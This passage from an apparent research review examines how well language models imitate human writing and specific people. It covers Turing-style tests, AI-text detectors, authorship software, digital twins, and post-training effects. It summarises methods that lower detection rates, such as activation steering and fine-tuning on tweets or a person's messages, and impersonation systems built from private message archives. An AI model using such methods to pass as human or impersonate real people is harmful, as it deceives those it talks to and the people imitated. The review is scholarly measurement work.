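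These results are not evidence of a trend, because the seven models came out within little more than a year of one another. But Nieth and colleagues published their human samples and settings, so anyone can look for a trend by placing later models on the same scale.

### Whether newer text is harder to catch

One large study did find a change in text from the newest models that could count as progress. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 assistants the same 1,000 writing prompts, each based on an existing human text and usually asking for 150 to 300 words. All 15 then judged every text, including the 1,000 human originals. Two of the models dated from 2023 or early 2024, five from 2024–25 and eight from 2026. Because all 15 were post-trained and worked from the same prompts, this study compares generations more cleanly than the news study does.

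The table gives the share of machine texts that each group of judges took for human, with the share of human texts they wrongly called machine-written in the last column:

| Judges | Text from 2023–24 models | Text from 2024–25 models | Text from 2026 models | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 models | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 models | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
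| 2026 models | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest judges called nearly everything human, so their row is of little use for this comparison. The other two groups of judges missed more of the 2026 text than of the older text, and the 2026 judges missed about twice as much. Four companies had a model in both of the later groups. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 9 to 11 percentage points less accurate at judging text from each company's newer model than from its older one.

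The best judges were almost equally accurate on older and newer models. GPT-5.5 was right 98.9 per cent of the time when the machine texts came from older models and 98.8 per cent when they came from the 2026 models. Most of the increase in missed texts comes from two weaker judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. The newest models' writing apparently has fewer of the patterns that let weaker judges detect older models, but still enough for a strong judge to detect it.

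An accuracy of 98.8 per cent also means that the total variation distance between the human and machine texts is at least 0.98. The maximum is 1, so a strong judge has almost no room to register improvement on texts of this length. The gap per token could have halved without much effect on GPT-5.5's score. Shorter texts would better show whether it had.

Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the increase that Yuan and colleagues found, since the 2026 judges were probably trained on much less text from models released around the same time than from older ones.

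Yuan and colleagues' results conflict less with the apparent decline than they seem to. Their middle generation includes GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the largest Qwen 2.5 model, which Gude and colleagues counted as newer models. Judges caught text from that generation about as easily as text from the first. Text became harder to catch only with later models, which neither Gude and colleagues nor Kendro and colleagues had tested. Of all 15 models, Llama 3.3 was the easiest to catch and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, was the hardest.

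### The models of 2026

More recent models have not clearly reversed the decline in measured features. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, along with five small open models. They counted features that slow readers down, such as strings of three or more nouns and long distances between related words. For human writing, they used film and television subtitles as a stand-in for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding, and school essays.

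All nine recent models used more word pairs that never occur in the human texts. They also more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that usually need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". The small Llama models and the two small Olmo models not trained in extended reasoning were closer to the school essays on these measures. Here again, less advanced models wrote more like people, although the small models differ from the others in size and training as well as age.

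Clark and colleagues also found the opposite change between Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, which scored lower on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features. In eight cases, the difference exceeded the margin of error. Since recent models mostly overuse the features, lower scores generally bring Opus 5.5 closer to people. One pair of releases does not establish a trend, but it shows that newer models do not always have these habits more strongly than their predecessors.

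Meanwhile, each company's models have kept a recognisable style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models which company's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It succeeded even with texts by two models released after it, which it could not have seen in training, so it must have recognised habits those models shared with earlier ones from the same companies.

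In their explanations, the judging models mentioned some of these habits, associating GPT with leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude with putting spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. These explanations may not describe how the judges actually reached their verdicts, but the judges' accuracy does not depend on them. One would expect this carryover of style from one release to the next if companies were not trying to make their assistants write like people in general.

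### Prompts and readers

Most of these studies used plain requests for a piece of writing, and none searched for the prompt that would make a model's text most human. That matters because a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in live chats. Nieth and colleagues varied the instructions most. For the conversations, they described the speakers' ages, dialects and occupations and tried four other wordings of the prompt, which changed the distances but not the ranking of the models. In all five kinds of text, they also gave the models up to three human examples. The examples brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to human writing in stories and news but otherwise made little difference, and no model got within the range of distances expected between two human samples.

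So adding a little context or a few examples does not eliminate the difference between a model's writing and human writing. A prompt written specifically to hide the model's habits might do more, as might further training. Until someone tests these methods on both old and new models, the results describe only what models write by default, not what they could write.

Conversation shows how poorly a model's distance from people in linguistic features can predict whether it will pass as human. Relative to the difference between human samples, models were many times further from people in spoken conversation than in how-to articles. Yet judges in conversation picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people. The tasks differed, since Nieth and colleagues had models invent dialogue to compare with recorded speech, while Jones and Bergen's witnesses typed short messages. Even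 so, interrogators do not count features such as nominalisations, and they can enjoy talking to a witness who uses slightly too many adjectives.

None of the four main comparisons tested whether human readers could tell the texts apart. However, Kendro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and Laporte showed people personal narratives by human writers, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Vocabulary was less varied in ChatGPT-3.5's narratives than in the human ones, and more varied in ChatGPT-4's, but the readers couldn't reliably recognise either model's writing.

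## Imitating one particular person

When a machine has to imitate one particular person, its designers can't choose a convenient persona, and the judge may know the person well. For example, if a man always answers questions about his weekend by complaining about his football team, the reply "It was lovely!" would make his sister suspicious, even though many other people say it.

A man's sister knows roughly how he replies, while a stranger can only compare a reply with what people in general might say. The same short chat therefore gives the sister much more evidence, so testing with her could still measure progress after short tests with strangers have reached their ceiling.

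### Friends and strangers as judges

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly compared friends and strangers as judges. They used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations, all running on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The volunteer and the imitations answered 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about personal opinions. Judges ranked the six replies to each question by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read only a basic profile.

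The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any imitation's reply. The strangers did not, and ranked one imitation significantly above the volunteer. That imitation looked up relevant old messages before answering but had no further training on them. The friends found the imitations without further training the least convincing.

The answers to one question suggest why. When asked whether big or smaller cities appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The imitation that had beaten the volunteer among strangers also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A stranger has no reason to doubt that reply, but the friends ranked it last on average.

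The study covers one volunteer and twelve judges. Its significance tests treat each ranking as independent, although the same few people made all of them, so the differences are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

GPT-4o's results support the same conclusion. In one of Jones's two-party tests, strangers judged it human 77 per cent of the time when it had a persona. But when *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) had it imitate people the judges knew, it passed in only 5 per cent of 93 chats. The prompts and chat lengths also differed, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

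Shi and colleagues recruited 114 people who knew at least one of 12 targets. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the target or a machine, then said which it was. Of the judges' characteristics, only how often they texted the target and how much experience they had with AI significantly predicted their accuracy. Even close friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the target, so accuracy seems to depend on knowing how someone writes.

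The most reliable way to identify the machines was to ask about something current, such as the target's location or the latest Super Bowl half-time show. The models had no access to such information. A system with web search could look up the show, but probably not the target's location.

### Prompting, retrieval and further training

Developers mainly give a model information about a person by putting samples of her writing in the prompt, having the system retrieve relevant messages from an archive before each reply, or training the model further on her messages (fine-tuning). Shi and colleagues compared several combinations of these methods. Every machine in the table except the one marked "no memory" also had a memory system that retrieved summaries of events from the target's messages.

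| Witness | Chats | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 94 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 111 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the largest set, no memory | 93 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the largest set | 108 | 44% |
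| The real person | 285 | 71% |

The real people scored 71 per cent, so a perfect imitation would too. Converting the two-party scores to three-party scores, with the method that gave about 41 per cent for GPT-4, gives about 32 per cent for the best system here and about 20 per cent for Claude.

A model with eight billion parameters beat far more capable prompted models after fine-tuning that cost less than five dollars. The prompted models' low scores are therefore at least partly due to poor elicitation. However, the prompt contained only one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages, while even the smallest fine-tuning set had 500 examples, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning would still win if the prompt contained as much of the person's writing.

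The prompted models were too polished and enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones sometimes changed the subject or their opinion mid-conversation. Memory seemed to help on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday. It seemed to hurt slightly on general ones, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, because the system sometimes forced remembered details into the chat. Both effects were small enough to be due to chance.

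Guo and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and habitual phrasing matter, while retrieval helped most with questions of opinion. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in roughly the right style. The retrieval system correctly drew on the message history to mention *The Lord of the Rings*, but sounded less like an individual. Combining the two methods worked best, with judges ranking the combination above retrieval alone in 69 per cent of direct comparisons and above fine-tuning alone in 61 per cent.

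Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages their best system could use. Its replies shared more words with the volunteer's real ones as the history grew to about eight years, but the overlap then levelled off and fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the oldest messages were out of date. This result comes from one person's data and a crude measure of word overlap, so it has no bearing on whether models are still improving.

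### The Personal Imitation Game

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) returned to Turing's original arrangement, in which the machine replaces a human impostor. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players, a person she knows (the target) and an impostor pretending to be him.

They first ran the game with people only, in ten groups of three who knew one another well. Everyone played each role once. The players had to discuss an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stranded on a skyscraper, and the rules barred personal questions that would have revealed the real target at once, such as what the judge had given the target for his birthday. Judges picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57 per cent), which does not differ significantly from chance, though their average confidence was 80 per cent.

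The machine imitated the paper's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, without fine-tuning. Each prompt contained his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The machine also searched an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years and added the 50 most relevant passages. It delayed its replies to match a human pace.

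Twenty of the author's friends took part in pairs, without knowing that a machine was involved. In the first round, the system and one friend from each pair both pretended to be the author, and the other friend judged. Seven of the 10 judges chose the system. In the last round, each friend judged the real author against the system, and 13 of the 20 chose the author. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

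The result is compatible with the system being as convincing as the author or being easy to tell apart from him, since the 95 per cent interval for its win rate against him runs from about 18 to 57 per cent. If its true win rate were the observed 35 per cent, the researchers would need roughly 90 rounds for a good chance of distinguishing it from 50 per cent. The interval for the first round is even wider, at 40 to 89 per cent.

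By Turing's standard, the system should be compared with human impostors. The system won 7 of 20 rounds (35 per cent), while the human impostors in the first study won 13 of 30 (43 per cent). That difference could easily be chance, and the comparison is loose because the two studies had different targets and judges.

The design partly favoured the machine, because the author had to answer two judges at once while a separate copy of the system handled each chat. But both friends had already read the system's messages in the first round, which may have helped them recognise it later. The lead author also built the system, helped design the test and recruited his own friends as judges. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the game, rather than the scores, as their main contribution.

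The human results also suggest that this version of the game may have little room to measure progress. Friends with no preparation won 43 per cent of the time as impostors, so a ten-minute discussion of an elephant reveals little about who is talking. Longer conversations or fewer restrictions on personal questions would probably make the test harder to pass.

The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. Judges recognised the author's style in the system's messages but often found it exaggerated. The system used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in identically formatted messages, and said "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when the author usually says it at the end. One judge called the players incompetent and became suspicious when the system did not object, because the author would have. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans,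 where they had travelled together. Some of this may come from the prompt's instruction to stay on topic. The prompt also included an instruction not to repeat messages, which the model evidently did not follow well.

When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. A machine can therefore pass as human with most judges and still fail to pass as the person it is imitating.

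### Ordinary authors and authorship tests

Judges who know the target are hard to recruit in large numbers, so researchers who study many targets use authorship software, which learns a person's style from texts known to be theirs. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 writers of news articles, work emails, forum posts and blogs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style.

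One authorship program listed the five people who most likely wrote each text. The table shows how often the right author was among them, for the real texts and for Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations. The last column gives the share of the imitations written with samples that the detector GPTZero classified as human.

| Kind of text | Real text | Gemini, no samples | Gemini, five samples | Taken for human |
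|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 88% | 92% | 20% |
| Email | 80% | 29% | 60% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 90% | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| Blogs | 96% | 20% | 44% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The news result is weaker evidence of imitation because Gemini scored nearly as well without seeing any of the author's writing. Each journalist tended to cover particular subjects, so the summary it was given was often enough to identify the author. The email result has a similar problem. In a second test, software judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. It accepted about 96 per cent of the emails written with samples of the author's writing, but also about 85 per cent of those written without them. It accepted no more than 21 per cent of the blog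 imitations, even with samples.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the styles of many others, so that the content could not reveal who was being imitated. They used emails from the same Enron archive, as well as text messages and tweets. The imitations failed the authorship tests. Some of the tests even rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied. A more varied vocabulary also distinguished ChatGPT's essays from people's.

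GPTZero classified fewer than 55 per cent of the imitations as human in every combination of model and kind of text that Wang and colleagues tested, and often fewer than 20 per cent. For GPT-4o, it classified 17 per cent of emails as human and less than 1 per cent of every other kind of text. Wang and colleagues warn that GPTZero may be especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models, so Gemini's higher figures do not show that it imitated people better.

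They also found that imitations could pass as human on GPTZero more often without resembling the author more closely. When they chose forum samples about as long as the text to be written, the share that GPTZero classified as human rose from 11 to 52 per cent. The authorship scores barely moved, and a direct comparison of stylistic features matched the imitations to the right author less often than before. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference on any test. No people judged the imitations, and someone who knew an author might have accepted more or fewer of them than the software did.

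Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles. The task was still difficult for most of them. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. A test that rewards similarity will count such copying as progress unless researchers check for it.

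### Matching someone's answers

A machine could predict a person's opinions without being able to imitate their word choice, spelling and jokes, or the reverse. Researchers who build "digital twins", simulations of real individuals for use in surveys and experiments, mostly test only whether the simulation's answers match the person's.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They created a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked both the person and the twin new questions. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. The average correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship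 and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.15 when the model had only demographic facts, such as age and income, and 0.08 when it had no personal information.

Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale, which gives an accuracy of 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 that the model scored without any personal information. Random answers scored 0.629.

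An earlier study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews, reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can predict the pattern of almost anyone's answers if it knows what most people prefer, such as a holiday over having a tooth pulled. That knowledge doesn't help it tell two people apart, which is the point of imitating an individual.

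The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not.

*TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark that tests language as well as opinions, suggests that the distinction between voice and answers is too coarse. Models did best on word choice and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and recalling the person's past.

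Peng and colleagues tried several models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero, which raised the correlation to 0.23. This looks like a plateau across model generations, though only in predicting people's answers from questionnaires. They did not test whether the newer models would sound more like the people they were simulating.

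## How assistant training changes a model's imitation of people

The prompted assistants that Shi and colleagues tested were too polished and enthusiastic to imitate particular people well. Much of that manner comes from post-training. Several research teams have measured how far post-training moves a model's text from human text, and others have tried to reverse the shift.

### From matching people to pleasing raters

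A base model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies in its training text. Suppose a fifth of people say "It was lovely!" when a colleague asks about their weekend. If the model gives that reply a probability above 20 per cent, it has to give the other replies less, and its loss is higher whenever someone in the training text uses one of them. Training therefore keeps grumpy and careless replies about as common as they are in the text.

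Post-training usually begins with examples of good answers. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of answers that people wrote or chose to be clear, helpful and polite. The model therefore learns the range of writing in those answers instead of the full range of human writing.

Developers then have people or grading programs rate complete answers, and they adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. A rating says how good one answer is, and nothing about how often people would give it. If raters like "It was lovely!" slightly better than "Too short", the model earns the most by giving the cheerful reply every time. To keep the model from going that far, developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. A standard result gives the probabilities that best balance the two:

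Q(x) = B(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

B(x) is the probability of reply *x* before this stage, r(x) is its rating, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that B matches people exactly and that raters give "It was lovely!" one point more than either of the other replies. (The figures are invented.)

| Reply | People and starting model | Stronger penalty (β = 0.5) | Weaker penalty (β = 0.25) |
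|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine, thanks" | 50% | 22% | 4% |
| "Too short" | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| "It was lovely!" | 20% | 65% | 93% |

The total variation distance between the model's replies and people's rises from 0 to 0.45 and then to 0.73, although the model never sends a reply that people don't. A single reply of "It was lovely!" would make nobody suspicious. But an assistant makes similar choices thousands of times, such as whether to open with praise or end on a hopeful note, and someone who reads enough of its output will notice the habit.

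Nothing in the formula favours politeness. Raters with a taste for rudeness would narrow the model's output just as much, around rude replies.

### The same openings, continued three ways

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants built from them, using open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They had both kinds of model continue the openings of 500 human texts, divided equally among news, student essays, short stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20 per cent of the length of the human original.

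Their first measure was overlap with existing human writing. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a huge collection of pre-2023 text, then averaged the lengths of these runs. The human continuations had the most overlap in all five kinds of text, the base models came next and the assistants had the least, though the differences were weaker for opinion pieces. This fits the account above, but overlap is an imperfect measure of fidelity because a model can also raise it by reproducing memorised passages.

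The contrast was much larger on the second measure, how often detectors flagged the text as AI-written. Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the assistants' continuations and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag the assistants more often, and it also made many mistakes on human text.

These figures probably exaggerate how human the base models' text was. GPTZero's training text probably came mostly from assistants, so the detector may miss text from base models. Anand and colleagues also filtered out base continuations that had broken down, so they compared the assistants with the base models' better output.

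The prompts differed too. A base model continued 75 to 100 tokens of human writing, while an assistant received an instruction, a description of the subject and only the first 50 tokens, so the base models had more human style to copy. Anand and colleagues checked how much the format mattered by giving three assistants the same plain text as their base models. The detection rate was still higher for the assistants, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. Post-training therefore accounts for a substantial part of the difference, but how much varies greatly from model to model.

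### A direction inside the model

Anand and colleagues also looked for the assistant style in the models' internal activity. As a model writes, each of its layers reads and adds to a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found the average point for an assistant and for its base model, and treated the line from the base model's point to the assistant's as the direction in which post-training had moved the model. They then had the assistant write again while they cancelled its activity along that direction, a method they call PASTA.

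Cancelling this direction reduced the share of text that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of the eleven assistants. (Anand and colleagues write eight, but their table lists seven.) Cancelling a random direction changed the share by less than two points in the four models where they tried it. So for many assistants, much of what Pangram detects depends on a single direction.

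The method barely worked on OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, where the rate fell by about six points. Their assistant style is either spread more widely through the model or lies somewhere the method did not find. The researchers also used Pangram to choose which layer's direction to cancel, which favours the method on that detector. The text became less detectable on most other detectors too, but usually by much less.

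The intervention also undid some of the benefits of post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the assistants' text to the base models' for fluency in 94 per cent of comparisons before the intervention and 66 per cent after it. The altered assistants stayed on topic almost as reliably as before, but their writing was blunter and less orderly. Cancelling more of the direction lowered detection further but made the writing progressively worse. In a small evaluation, human judges agreed with Claude about which version was better in each pairing.

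It is harder to say how much fidelity the method restores. Anand and colleagues warn that a lower detection rate means only that the text has fewer of the regularities a detector can pick up, not that it matches human writing. A text can also lose the assistant's habits by becoming clumsy. They also could not tell which part of post-training creates the style, because the example answers, ratings, safety rules and chat format all change between a base model and its assistant. Finding out would require a series of models that share a base and differ in one of these at a time.

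### Base models are detectable too

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that a detector trained on base-model text did not struggle to identify it, which suggests that post-training is not the only thing separating models from people. Their detector, DivEye, uses a small language model to calculate the surprisal of each token and measures how surprisal varies through the text, including how abruptly it rises and falls. The idea came from a comparison of 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, in which the human essays had higher and more variable surprisal.

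Basani and Chen attribute this difference to training that maximises the likelihood of text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that matched people perfectly would be surprising as often as they are. Post-training and settings that stop a model from choosing improbable words are more likely causes.

One test of the effect of post-training used eight versions of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers publish the model at each stage. A single detector, trained on text from all eight versions, was right 97.3 per cent of the time on the base model. It was right every time on the versions trained with pairs of better and worse answers, and on those trained to reason at length before answering. The mechanism predicts this order, but the difference is tiny. For example, four mistakes in 150 texts would produce the base model's score, and chance could explain a gap of that size.

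DivEye's 97 per cent for the base model matters more, because it shows that the model's text has regularities that software can learn. If half of the test texts were human, the total variation distance between human text and the base model's was at least 0.95. Pangram's 9 per cent therefore shows only that base-model text lacks an assistant's habits. Some of the regularities that DivEye detected may come from the generation settings, which Basani and Chen varied, rather than from what the base model had learned.

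### Replies on social media

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared base models and assistants on much shorter and less formal text. Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit, each in the style of a particular user. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones.

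When the prompt described the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect. Only Llama and Mistral had both a base model and an assistant in the comparison, and the two Mistral models came from different releases, so there are few pairs from which to judge the effect of post-training. Although the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model and Apertus were relatively hard to detect, they were among the models that differed from people on the most categories of topic and emotion.

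Pagan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B was about as detectable as the smaller models, or slightly more so. One large model from one family is too little evidence to show that size makes no difference.

A description of the user barely helped any model, whereas persona prompts helped a lot in Jones and Bergen's chats. Those prompts included rules about how to type, while these descriptions mostly covered the user's interests and manner. The judge here was also a classifier rather than a person. Samples of the user's replies and relevant earlier posts did help. With the best combination of methods, the classifier's accuracy on the base models fell to between 75 and 85 per cent. Fine-tuning on users' posts tended to make the assistants harder to detect, but sometimes made the base models easier to detect. This would be expected if fine-tuning mainly removes an assistant's habits, which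 a base model doesn't have.

Pagan and colleagues consider their most important finding to be a trade-off in which replies became less similar in meaning to what the real user had written as they became harder to detect. On Bluesky, for instance, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

But a perfect imitation of people could produce the same fall. In the weekend example, a program that always answers "Fine, thanks" will match a given person's reply half the time, while one that uses all three replies as often as people do will match only 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The second program imitates people in general perfectly but scores worse, because people differ and nobody can guess which reply a given person chose. To show a real trade-off, researchers would need to know how similar two human replies to the same message usually are.

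### Fine-tuning on tweets

The clearest reversal of the assistant style comes from Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*. They asked four assistants to write tweets that took a given position on subjects such as Brexit and abortion, then fine-tuned the assistants on unrelated tweets from 2019 and asked again. For each version, they trained a new classifier on its own tweets and on human ones, which gives the detector every advantage. (They call the unmodified assistants "base" models, but all four had already been through post-training.)

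| Model | Detected as released | After 800 tweets | After 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 72.3% | 71.6% |

As released, the four models look about equally bad at imitation, and the most capable, GPT-4o, is slightly easier to detect than the others. After fine-tuning, the order reverses and the differences between the models grow, with GPT-4o now the hardest to detect. The assistant style had hidden these differences, so a comparison of released assistants could suggest a plateau even while the underlying models improved. The table doesn't show improvement over time, since all four models date from 2024. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also work differently from the method the researchers used on Llama.

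The result also conflicts with Pagan and colleagues' finding about model size. The two studies used different tasks, and among the Llama models alone, the larger one had only a modest advantage.

Two thousand tweets are very few compared with a model's pretraining data, so they are unlikely to have taught GPT-4o how people write on social media. More plausibly, GPT-4o had already learned this and fine-tuning elicited the ability.

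Fine-tuning removed most of the obvious differences between GPT-4o's tweets and human ones. Before fine-tuning, if one picked a tweet of each kind at random, the chance that GPT-4o's had more emojis was 92 percentage points higher than the chance that it had fewer. Fine-tuning cut this gap to 5 points, and the equivalent gap for length fell from 60 to 8. GPT-4o used too many hashtags before fine-tuning and too few afterwards.

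Fine-tuning also made the tweets harder for people to identify. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 participants online to label tweets as human or machine-written. The participants' accuracy was 61.2 per cent for the ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9 per cent for the fine-tuned one, a statistically significant drop. Ordinary readers could therefore barely detect the fine-tuned model from a single tweet, but the classifier's accuracy was still 71.6 per cent, which means that the total variation distance between human and fine-tuned tweets was at least 0.43.

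### Rewarding the signs of a human

Fine-tuning on human text returns a model to its original task of prediction. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, instead kept the methods of post-training and changed the reward. They gave GPT-5 the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games and asked it to pick the human in each pair and explain its choice. They distilled 2,735 explanations into 32 statements about how a witness talks, such as "keeps replies brief and casual". GPT-5 then rated each witness on every statement, and a simple statistical model learned to weight the ratings to tell people from machines. It was right about 77 per cent of the time, and almost as often with only 16 statements.

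Hasan and colleagues generated imaginary conversations between doctors and patients and scored them, using the weighted total as the reward. They then trained seven assistants of different sizes to favour the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. Scores rose for all seven, with no clear relation between a model's size and its gain.

In a test of whether people noticed, 69 participants played a doctor and talked to two chatbots side by side, both playing the same patient. They then said which chatbot seemed more human and how sure they were, and less certain choices counted less.

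| Chatbot | Average score in 326 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B with HAL training | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B without it | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.3% |

The scores come from comparisons between chatbots, not with people, so a score above 50 per cent means only that a chatbot seemed more human than the other two on average. Hasan and colleagues also give each chatbot a chess-style rating, and the ratings imply that the trained Qwen would be judged more human than the untrained one about 55 per cent of the time. By subtraction, only 108 comparisons were between those two, too few to reliably distinguish 55 per cent from 50. The evidence that the training worked is therefore suggestive at best, although participants did mention brevity and casual language among their reasons, much as expected when the reward was designed.

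HAL may also have the same narrowing effect as ordinary post-training. The trained Qwen's conversations varied less than before on several of the 16 traits, including brevity. People are sometimes brief and sometimes write at length, so a model that is always brief has only replaced one fixed style with another. That may persuade more judges without bringing the variation in its text any closer to people's.

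Some of the weights are also odd. Natural, idiomatic phrasing counts against a witness, even though it is on the list because GPT-5 cited it as a sign of a human. The weights reflect which traits separated people from machines in one set of games, where the persona prompt had already made many of the machines slangy. A reward built on these weights will push a model towards the traits those machines lacked.

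### What an assistant's default style can establish

A released assistant with no special prompt shows only one way of using the underlying model. Another prompt or further training may produce a closer imitation of people, so the assistant's ordinary fidelity is a lower bound on what its developers could get from that model. Dawkins and colleagues' results show how loose this bound can be, since four models looked alike until fine-tuning separated them. GPT-4.5 also became more persuasive with a persona prompt, so its ordinary persuasiveness was a lower bound too. An assistant's ordinary fidelity can also rise without any improvement in the underlying model if its developers change what they reward.

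Nobody outside the companies can say how loose the bound is for the largest closed models. The comparisons of base models with assistants all used open models, most of them small. OLMo-3 had seven billion parameters, and Pagan and colleagues tested one large Llama base model but no assistant of the same size. GPT-4o is the most capable model fine-tuned in these studies, and Dawkins and colleagues had to start from the assistant because OpenAI does not publish the base model. They could not tell whether the remaining difference from human tweets came from post-training or from a limit of the model itself. Heavier post-training may erase some of a model's ability to imitate people instead of hiding it, in which case fine-tuning on a few thousand tweets would restore less of that ability.

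The limited evidence on newer closed assistants points towards improvement. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports experiments in which more than 3,800 human interrogators found GPT-5's responses harder to tell from people's than GPT-4's were. GPT-5 also scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the 16 traits in Hasan and colleagues' doctor-and-patient conversations, though GPT-5 was the judge. Neither comparison includes a base model, so the gain could have come from pretraining or assistant training.

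## Why public releases may not show what models can do

If the models that companies release stopped imitating people any better, the cause might lie in the models or only in how companies prepare them for release. The argument for discounting a flat public record has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The general capability of language models has kept rising.
2. A more capable model could imitate people more closely if someone trained it or asked it to.
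3. Companies shape the models they release for other purposes.
4. So a flat record among public releases does not show that the underlying models have stopped improving at imitation.

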